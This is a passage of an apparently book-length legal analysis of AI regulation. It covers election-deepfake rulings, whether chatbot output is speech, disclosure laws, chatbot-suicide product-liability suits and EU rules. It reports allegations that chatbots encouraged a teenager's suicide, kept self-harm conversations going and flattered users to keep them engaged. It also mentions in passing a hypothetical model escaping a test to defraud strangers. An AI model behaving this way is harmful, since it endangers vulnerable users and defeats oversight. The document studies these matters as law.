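Removal duties also don't cover images that nobody posts, such as a fake that an app shows only to the user who asked for it. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that Britain plans to bring AI chatbots under its rules on illegal content. That would put a duty on the company running the app. If someone makes the image with a downloaded model on a home computer, no company is involved, and the police have to find the image before they can enforce the law against creating it.

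## Election deepfakes and the First Amendment: when an output counts as speech

American legislatures have had more trouble regulating fake videos of politicians than fake sexual images. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts apply it most strictly when the speech is about candidates. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled against two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it violated the First Amendment and the other because it conflicted with a federal statute that protects websites.

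The dispute began when Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as Mr Reagan, made a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire" and a "deep state puppet". Elon Musk reposted it on X, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that manipulating a voice like this should be illegal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. Newsom signed both election deepfake bills on 17 September 2024, and Kohls sued the same day. The satirical website the Babylon Bee, the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert and two platforms, X Corp. and Rumble, filed their own suits, according to Pollard's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Judge John Mendez heard all the cases together.

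### One law for speakers, one for platforms

AB 2839 banned people from posting or reposting "materially deceptive" audio and video, meaning digitally made or altered material that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. The ban covered material that showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened and was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that could falsely undermine confidence in a result. The ban applied from 120 days before an election to 60 days after, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the first ruling in the case, by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Anyone who received a banned video could sue for damages. Satire was legal only with a label stating that it had been manipulated.

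X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) sets out the duties AB 2655 put on platforms with at least a million Californian users. A platform had to give Californians a way to report election deepfakes, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove or label the material within 72 hours. It also had to find and remove copies of anything it had taken down. Candidates and officials could ask a court to order a removal, but nobody could sue a platform for removing too much.

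### How American courts test a law on speech

A court first asks whether the law depends on what people say, because the answer determines how much the government has to prove. A limit on loudspeaker volume is content-neutral, because it treats a campaign speech and a rock song alike. A ban on playing campaign speeches through loudspeakers is content-based. If the ban covers only speeches that criticise the mayor, it is also viewpoint-based, the kind of law courts distrust most.

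| Kind of rule | Test | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on speech because of its content | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Content-neutral limit, or a rule on conduct that also affects expression | Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and little unnecessary burden on speech |
| Duty on a business to state facts about what it sells | *Zauderer* | The facts are uncontroversial, and the duty is reasonable and not unduly burdensome |
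| Rule on conduct that expresses nothing | Rational basis | A legitimate purpose and a sensible connection to it |

Most laws fail strict scrutiny, but intermediate scrutiny is much easier to pass. Applying the intermediate standard in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest, because the government had administrative reasons for wanting the cards intact. The disclosure test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs, and the Court let Ohio punish the omission.

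Some kinds of speech, such as fraud and defamation, have little or no protection, but lies are not automatically among them. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. California therefore couldn't defend AB 2839 just by pointing out that deepfakes are false.

### Why AB 2839 failed

In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California applied strict scrutiny for three reasons. The law covered only certain topics. It punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that helped one. It also let candidates post labelled fakes of themselves, an option Kohls did not have unless his video counted as satire.

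California met the first half of the test because Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections. He cited the 2024 robocalls in President Biden's voice that urged New Hampshire voters to stay at home. But the state hadn't shown that milder measures would fail. Victims can already sue for defamation, and the state could pay for public education about AI. The legislature could also write a narrower law, such as one against false statements about when and where to vote, or one that let only the injured candidate sue.

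This is the most debatable part of the ruling. A defamation suit can take years, which is too slow for a campaign that lasts months. California's expert testified that political deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract. Mendez preferred the plaintiffs' expert, who pointed to corrections by Grok and by X users through Community Notes. It is unclear how many voters see such corrections in time. Under strict scrutiny the state has the burden of proof, so this uncertainty counted against California.

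The labeling requirement for satire also failed. In many videos the label would have filled the whole screen, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague. A fake of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and enrage everyone else, so nobody can say in advance whether it is likely to harm her prospects. California's lawyer took no position when the court asked whether the law covered Kohls's Harris video. Graders in China have the same difficulty judging whether content damages the national image, but the vagueness doesn't invalidate the rule there.

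The order protects only the named plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839. California could in theory still enforce the law against others, but they would cite Mendez's reasoning.

### Why AB 2655 failed

Mendez based his ruling on AB 2655 on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, not the First Amendment. Section 230 forbids courts to treat a website as the publisher of information someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. Deciding whether to remove or label a post is a publisher's work, so a state can't make a platform liable for deciding wrongly. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars enforcement against X and Rumble and leaves their constitutional claims undecided. According to X Corp., California then agreed with the other plaintiffs not to enforce the law against any service that Section 230 protects.

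Congress can't override the First Amendment, but it can amend Section 230 or pass a separate statute that Section 230 doesn't block. The federal Take It Down Act gives platforms a removal duty much like the one in California's AB 2655, but the Section 230 clause that defeated AB 2655 doesn't apply to it, because the clause overrides only state and local laws. Section 230 also protects a company only from liability for information that others provide. When Grok makes an image, xAI has arguably helped to create it, so the company may have no Section 230 defence, though it could still raise the First Amendment.

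California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where the parties were still filing briefs in March 2026. The state argues that AB 2655 doesn't treat platforms as publishers, since it leaves them no choice about what to remove. X Corp. replies that Section 230 forbids taking away that choice, and that platforms would still have a choice, because they would have to judge what at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections had really said. California also argues that the platforms' only duty is to obey the law. Accepting that argument would exempt nearly every statute from Section 230, which the Ninth Circuit has applied to statutory claims before. Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a conservative legal group, asks the court to reject AB 2655 on First Amendment grounds as well.

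### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

More than half of the states have laws on election deepfakes, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen (The Washington Times, 2026). In two more of these states, judges who reached the constitutional question agreed with Mendez. In January 2026 a federal judge struck down a Hawaiian law against recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing votes (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). Montana banned AI content meant to deceive voters in the 60 days before an election. A former state senator whose campaign material showed three candidates holding pride flags challenged the law (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, 2026). *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (Manney, 2026) reports that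 a judge issued an injunction over viewpoint discrimination. The Babylon Bee has since sued New Mexico over the state's label for AI satire.

Minnesota's law against sharing deepfakes meant to influence an election, which makes doing so a crime, is still in force. A federal appeals court refused on procedural grounds to block it in February 2026, because a state legislator who challenged it alongside Kohls had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

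X Corp. sued Minnesota separately. The judge paused its constitutional claims until that appeal ended but let its Section 230 claim continue, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 she rejected X's request for an early ruling because X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. The law punishes people who spread deepfakes, and FindLaw reports that the judge thought X was unlikely to do so recklessly. None of these rulings decided whether Minnesota's law is constitutional.

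### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

Kohls used AI to make his own joke and published it himself, so Mendez did not need to decide whether AI output is itself speech. That question is harder when a chatbot writes an answer for one reader and no one else has seen it.

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's answer to a user's question is nobody's speech. Protected speech needs a speaker with rights, and a model has none. In his view, the developer isn't the speaker, because it built a system that can say almost anything and has neither thought of nor endorsed this particular answer, just as a parent isn't speaking when a child does. The user isn't the speaker either, since asking a question doesn't make the reply the user's own speech. Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives some weaker protection to AI that helps people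 speak or listen.

His argument is weakest where it infers that an output without a speaker lacks full protection. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans submit a written request before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, regardless of what rights the foreign senders had. His claim about users also fails when a user selects, edits and publishes an output, as Kohls did.

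In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment can protect AI output even though a program has no rights. The developer may express something through how it trains the model to answer, and users have a right to receive information and to use tools to compose their own speech. On this view, a law forbidding chatbots to criticise the president would violate readers' rights, which seems correct.

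The developer's right is the weakest part of this argument, because a company that can't predict an answer has hardly chosen to give it. Volokh and his co-authors rely more on the rights of users. Those rights are stronger but difficult to limit, because several exceptions to the First Amendment depend on what the speaker knew or intended. Incitement requires intent, and defaming a politician requires knowledge that the statement is false or reckless disregard for its truth. Courts would have to decide whose state of mind counts when a model wrote the words.

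Courts have not settled whether AI output counts as speech, but some judges have been cautious about treating it that way. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI decide which posts are hateful. In 2025, the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's death, declined to hold at an early stage that a chatbot's words were speech. In *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*, the privacy group EPIC welcomes a ruling that companies must show how their algorithmic feeds work and what they express before a court will block a law regulating them. If courts extend the requirement to chatbots, developers will have to produce evidence of their editorial choices.

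### Capability rules and the cases on code

Courts faced a version of the capability question in disputes over ordinary software. Source code is both text that programmers read and instructions that a machine carries out.

- In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that encryption source code was expression and that the government could not require a licence to publish it online. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it binds nobody.
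- *Junger v. Daley* (2000), from the Sixth Circuit, also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but allowed that its function might justify regulation under intermediate scrutiny.
- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The law was aimed at what the program did when it ran, whatever it conveyed to readers, so the court treated it as content-neutral.

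*Corley* is the most useful of these cases for a legislature. Like the law in that case, a law that restricts the release of a model because it can break into computers concerns what software does when it runs. If anything, a model's weights should get less protection than source code, since nobody can read an idea in them.

But *Corley* contrasted software with a recipe, which has no effect until a person understands it and decides to act. A model that explains how to make a poison is providing a recipe. A rule aimed at that capability would restrict the model's ability to inform people, so a court could call it content-based. The rule might still survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied more than intermediate scrutiny and upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even expert advice. A rule limited to instructions for weapons of mass destruction would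 have a similar justification. A general licensing requirement for releasing models would be riskier, especially if officials could refuse a licence for any reason or delay indefinitely, as the panel objected in *Bernstein*.

Minnesota is now testing a rule of this kind, a ban on AI "nudification" that applies to the companies providing the technology. xAI sued in July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and a judge has twice refused to block it. In September, the judge reasoned that a company facing irreparable harm would have acted sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). A guest on MPR News (2026) thought Minnesota's case was probably stronger than California's because intimate images are easier to regulate than political speech.

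### Process rules and forced disclosure

Most process duties, such as securing a model's weights or running tests, govern conduct and raise few free-speech problems. The problems start when a developer has to publish something. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary might tell an illustrator which sources a company used and when it collected them, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

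xAI sued just before the law took effect. It argued that the summary forced it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and to give up trade secrets, in breach of the Fifth, which protects property. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called the statute "modest on its face". IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists a further claim under the Fourteenth Amendment.

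In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training-transparency law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but an injunction requires that success be likely. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that he did not declare the law constitutional. Popular AI reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later.

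Much may depend on which test the appeals court chooses. Under *Zauderer*, AB 2013 looks fairly safe, since the source of a dataset is a fact about the developer's own product. xAI could answer that the summary isn't an advertisement, and that strict scrutiny applies when a state compels speech outside commerce. It could cite a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision that sided with X Corp. against another Californian law, which made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. But those reports, unlike a list of data sources, called for opinions on contested subjects. This distinction helps SB 53 less, because a safety framework contains a company's judgements about risk as well as facts.

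The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* supports California on the speech claim. The institute, which exists to defend free speech, argues that governments need substantial room to require accurate information about commercial products.

### When the output is an action

An AI agent also works by producing text. It deletes a file by writing a command and orders shoes by filling in a form, but that doesn't make the deletion or the purchase speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" because the law targets the hiring. Conduct gets First Amendment protection only if it is expressive in itself, like burning a flag. Under *Spence v. Washington* (1974), courts look for an intention to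 convey a particular message and an audience likely to understand it. An AI agent's accidental deletion of a customer's database meets neither condition.

A law that forbids AI agents to spend money without their users' consent would normally need only a legitimate purpose. The objections that defeated AB 2839 wouldn't apply, and Section 230 would rarely help the company, since placing an order isn't publishing somebody else's words. A court would still have to decide who acted. Techdirt reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a person, not the software, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law.

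Some of an AI agent's actions are also speech. Suppose a user tells an agent to support a candidate, and it buys advertisements, emails voters and posts a fake video of the opponent. A rule requiring the user to approve each payment regulates spending, whatever the advertisement says. A limit on automated emails per hour restricts speech regardless of its content, so it would face intermediate scrutiny. A ban on the video because it hurts the opponent would face the same test as AB 2839, unless a court accepted Salib's argument that a video no person wrote or reviewed is nobody's speech.

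## Chatbot deaths and product liability: from harmful words to defective design

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay after a defective product, such as a car or a water heater, injures someone. Since October 2024, American families have used it to sue chatbot companies after suicides, without waiting for AI legislation. These lawsuits partly avoid the free-speech problem that defeated California's ban on election deepfakes, because the families are suing over how the companies designed their software. The main difficulty is whether a complaint about the design really differs from a complaint about what the software wrote.

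### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and at the time it was rated for ages 12 and over. He mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic and sexual. He became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. On 28 February 2024 he told a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen that he could come home to her right away. It urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

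This account comes from the complaint his mother, Megan Garcia, filed against Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to take the complaint as true when she ruled on whether the case could go ahead. The founders had earlier built a chatbot at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety policies. They left and started Character Technologies. In August 2024 Google rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

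In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. AEI, a think tank, criticised that ruling as likely to deter AI development.

The company also argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product. In Florida, strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies only to products. The standard examples are tangible things like chairs. Courts generally refuse to extend it to words and ideas, so the maker of a violent video game isn't strictly liable if the story inspires a player to stab someone. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a plaintiff claimed that a driver distracted by the app had hit him. The alleged defect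 was in how the app worked, not in the information it contained.

Garcia objected to the content of the conversations, including the sexual exchanges and the remarks about suicide. She also objected to the app's design, because it didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from design defects like these and not from the ideas expressed in the app.

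She reasoned that the harmful conversations were only possible because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning would exclude few claims, since everything a chatbot writes is possible only because of its design. A stricter test would be whether someone can describe the defect without reading the messages. A missing age check passes this test, but a chatbot's insistence that it is a real person fails, because someone has to read its answers to discover it. Several of the defects alleged in later suits are of this second kind.

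Conway also allowed claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Google stayed in the case as an alleged supplier of components because Garcia said it had contributed technology and tailored computing services. Conway thought Google could plausibly have known that the product was defective, since its own employees had researched the dangers of its chatbots. Using such research as evidence gives companies a reason to avoid doing it, although a jury might also hold a lack of research against them.

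The case ended without a trial. A court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed that Garcia had settled with the company, its founders and Google, who also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). So Garcia never had to prove that the missing safeguards caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other courts are free to reject.

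### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. Fortune (2025) reported their allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were and let them continue because the company valued engagement over safety. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI already had the technology to block a conversation and used it on people seeking copyrighted material. In an amended version, the parents added an allegation that OpenAI had twice loosened its written instructions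 to the model about suicide in the year before Adam died.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. The company says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts had begun several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argues that he broke its terms of use.

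### What makes a design defective

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, like one bottle in a batch with a crack in the glass. This category fits chatbots poorly because everyone using a given version gets the same model. A design defect affects every copy. A warning defect exists if a reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Garcia claimed a warning defect, saying she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers.

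Under the consumer expectations test, one of the two main tests courts use for design defects, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Florida's Supreme Court endorsed this test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). Most parents would probably not expect a homework helper to discuss suicide with their child for months. It is harder to say what people expect of a chatbot's memory, or of how readily it agrees with them. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases that jurors can decide from everyday experience.

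The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer alternative. Many states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative existed. But in California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

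Suppose that long conversations about self-harm with a chatbot contribute to 40 deaths a year (all figures here are invented). The developer could add a safeguard that stops such a conversation and offers to connect the user to a crisis line. It would recognise 80 per cent of the dangerous conversations and prevent half of the deaths linked to them, or 40 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 16 deaths a year. It would also cut off half a million harmless conversations with novelists, nurses and others, and four people who had found some comfort in the chatbot would die because it stopped talking to them. Suppose also that each life is valued at $10 million.

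| Effect of the safeguard (invented figures) | Number a year | Value a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 16 | +$160 million |
| Deaths caused by the interruption | 4 | −$40 million |
| Harmless conversations cut off, at $20 each | 500,000 | −$10 million |
| Building and running the safeguard | – | −$10 million |
| Net benefit | – | +$100 million |

On these figures, leaving the safeguard out makes the design defective. That would change if the safeguard prevented fewer than 6 deaths, meaning it worked in under 19 per cent of the dangerous conversations it recognised, or if the interruption caused more than 14 deaths. Jurors don't make this calculation formally, and many would refuse to put a price on a life, but they have to weigh the same factors.

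The engineering cost matters far less than how well the detector works and what happens to people after an interruption, and probably only the developer can measure these. In *Raine*, the flagged messages suggest that detection worked, and the fact that ChatGPT blocked copyright requests suggests that it could also have stopped a conversation. OpenAI can answer that it already had a milder safeguard, referrals to help, and that ending the conversation might have left Adam worse off. To settle that, a court would want to see what OpenAI had tested and what it found.

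The injury came through the model's outputs, but the court ends up examining how the company developed the model. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune that the case would be about whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". The evidence for that is in test reports, release schedules and internal warnings, which are much the same documents that a rule on the development process covers.

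### The later suits

In February 2026 a judge granted a request to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The cases are now centralised in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*.

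The lawyers who asked for coordination consider ChatGPT defective because it remembers intimate details, imitates human empathy, flatters users by agreeing with them, presses them to keep talking and is available at all hours. Excessive agreement is a more promising basis for a claim than constant availability, which is a large part of what makes a chatbot useful, including to someone in distress at three in the morning. A developer can measure excessive agreement and train the model to do less of it.

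One of the newest cases shows how hard it can be to keep ideas out of a product liability claim. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died after conversations with ChatGPT in which "eudaimonia", the Greek philosophers' term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, his father told KQED. A discussion of Aristotle's ethics consists almost entirely of ideas, so under Conway's approach the family would need to tie the death to something else about the product.

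Other plaintiffs focus even less on what the chatbot said. A June 2026 complaint quotes warnings from OpenAI's own safety researchers and challenges decisions that Altman allegedly made for fear of falling behind competitors (Tech Justice Law Project, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2026). On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). As evidence, they cite insufficient testing before releases and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Iowa added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, and that count doesn't depend on anyone receiving a harmful message. Florida had sued in June, and California followed in November over safeguards in AI development (ABC News, *California sues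 OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

Lawsuits over mass shootings make a different kind of claim. The families of seven victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued in April, alleging that OpenAI should have alerted the police to the suspected shooter. Thirty other people who were at the shooting sued in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). In a Florida case over a university shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A duty to warn would require the company to watch its users and judge which of them are dangerous, which would considerably reduce everyone else's privacy.

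OpenAI lost at least one early ruling in April 2026, when a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over two deaths because the state cases would not resolve all the claims in the federal suit, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT is defective. No verdict had been reported in any of these cases by 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

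### Europe's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, settles by statute the question that Conway had to work out from the Lyft case. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 law still governs earlier ones. A substantially modified product can count as new, so a major update may bring an older chatbot under the new rules. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

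The directive still separates products from ideas, since its preamble says that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. A European court may therefore have to decide, much as Conway did, whether a family's complaint is about a chatbot's design or the information in its answers.

Victims have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after release. This standard is closer to the consumer expectations test than to the risk-utility test.

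An ordinary family couldn't prove much about a model from its own chat logs. The directive therefore lets victims who present a plausible case ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs already have broad rights to demand internal documents, so this matters more in Europe. The court must also presume a defect in any of these situations:

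- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.

Under another presumption, a victim who would still face excessive difficulty in proving a defect or a causal link, especially because of technical complexity, only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions. The one about safety rules allows a process rule to affect a liability case, since a developer that skipped a required safety measure might have to prove that its product wasn't defective.

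Software differs most from a water heater in how much control the manufacturer keeps after sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. The directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as these were within the manufacturer's control. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it at any time, so it will rarely have the defence. A developer that has published its model's weights has a better argument, because it can't update other people's copies.

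The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. It applies whether the harm came from words or an action. If an AI agent deletes someone's family photographs, the owner may have a claim. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so an agent's mistaken payment falls under other law.

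### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal version, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or supplying an unreasonably dangerous product. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it.

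The EU law and the bill both stop companies from using their terms of service to avoid liability. When the developer is abroad, the EU holds importers and other businesses inside the Union liable, while the bill would require the developer to appoint an American agent to accept service of lawsuits. The bill is closer than the EU law to the risk-utility test, since a plaintiff would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. It would also let states keep stronger protections, so it would set a minimum standard for plaintiffs rather than a single national rule.

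### Causation, open-ended duties and empty pockets

None of this helps a family that can't show that the chatbot caused the death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will probably depend on causation. JURIST reports that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide with it each week. At roughly the world average of nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of those 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many of them would leave troubling conversations behind.

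But the law doesn't require the defect to be the sole cause, and in California it is generally enough that it was a substantial factor. Chat logs give jurors unusually detailed evidence of what a person was thinking before and after each reply, but they don't show what would have happened if the conversation had stopped. Large trials of different safeguards would help more than another expert reading the same logs, and developers are in the best position to run them.

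Some critics think courts don't know enough to judge whether a chatbot's design is defective. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST, argues that strict liability assumes courts can weigh everything that matters, and that it will discourage systems whose benefits are large but hard to see. For example, someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide would have no reason to sue. Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* raises the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Many courts are hearing similar claims, so a design that satisfies one jury might not satisfy another.

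McGinnis's argument is strong against holding developers liable for every death that follows a conversation, but weaker against the risk-utility test, which lets developers defend themselves by proving those hidden benefits. Car makers have also complained about inconsistent juries for decades, but they have continued to make cars. AI developers face more uncertainty, because AI has no equivalent of the long record of crash statistics that helps show which car designs are safe.

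Shavell's point about losses that exceed a firm's assets also applies here. A large developer could probably pay damages for dozens of deaths. Compulsory insurance would help cover somewhat larger losses, but no insurer is likely to cover a disaster that kills millions.

### Ball's trade: certification for immunity

The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes replacing some of this liability with advance checks. The government would license private bodies to write safety standards. A developer could choose to have one of these bodies certify and annually audit it. In return, people harmed when a customer misused its models could not sue it in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence and product liability. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the protection.

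Ball would certify the company instead of each model, partly because developers now change their models almost weekly. He compares a developer to a phone company, which doesn't have to compensate people a fraudster calls. The comparison works for supplying a tool, but a chatbot might also write the fraudster's script, which a phone company doesn't do.

Developers would also be tempted to choose the most lenient certifier. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all its clients would then lose their immunity. This threat may be too severe to use, since it would also punish developers that had done nothing wrong. Making certifiers put up their own money and publish their test results might work better. Victims would still get nothing from a careful developer, so Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller incidents,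 such as those with less than $500 million in property damage.

The effect on a case like *Raine* would depend on what counts as misuse. OpenAI already argues that Adam broke its terms. If breaking the terms were enough, a developer could give itself immunity by forbidding whatever its product handles badly. A statute would need its own definition of misuse, which should probably exclude foreseeable use by vulnerable people. The state attorneys general could mostly proceed as before, since Ball's protection doesn't extend to consumer protection law. Developers would also stay liable for harm that no customer caused, such as when a model escapes from a test and defrauds strangers.

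## The EU's rules for general-purpose models: capability measured by computing power

Unlike a lawsuit over a death, the European Union's AI Act applies before harm occurs. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, as a product safety law for AI systems with a known purpose. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The Act entered into force in August 2024. It sorts AI systems by their intended use and general-purpose models by their capability, which it measures mainly by the amount of computing used to train them.

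### Systems by use, models by capability

For AI systems, the European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine bans, including one on social scoring and a new one on undressing tools. It classes other uses as high-risk, such as sorting CVs, marking exams and scoring people for credit. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Most other systems are subject to light duties or none.

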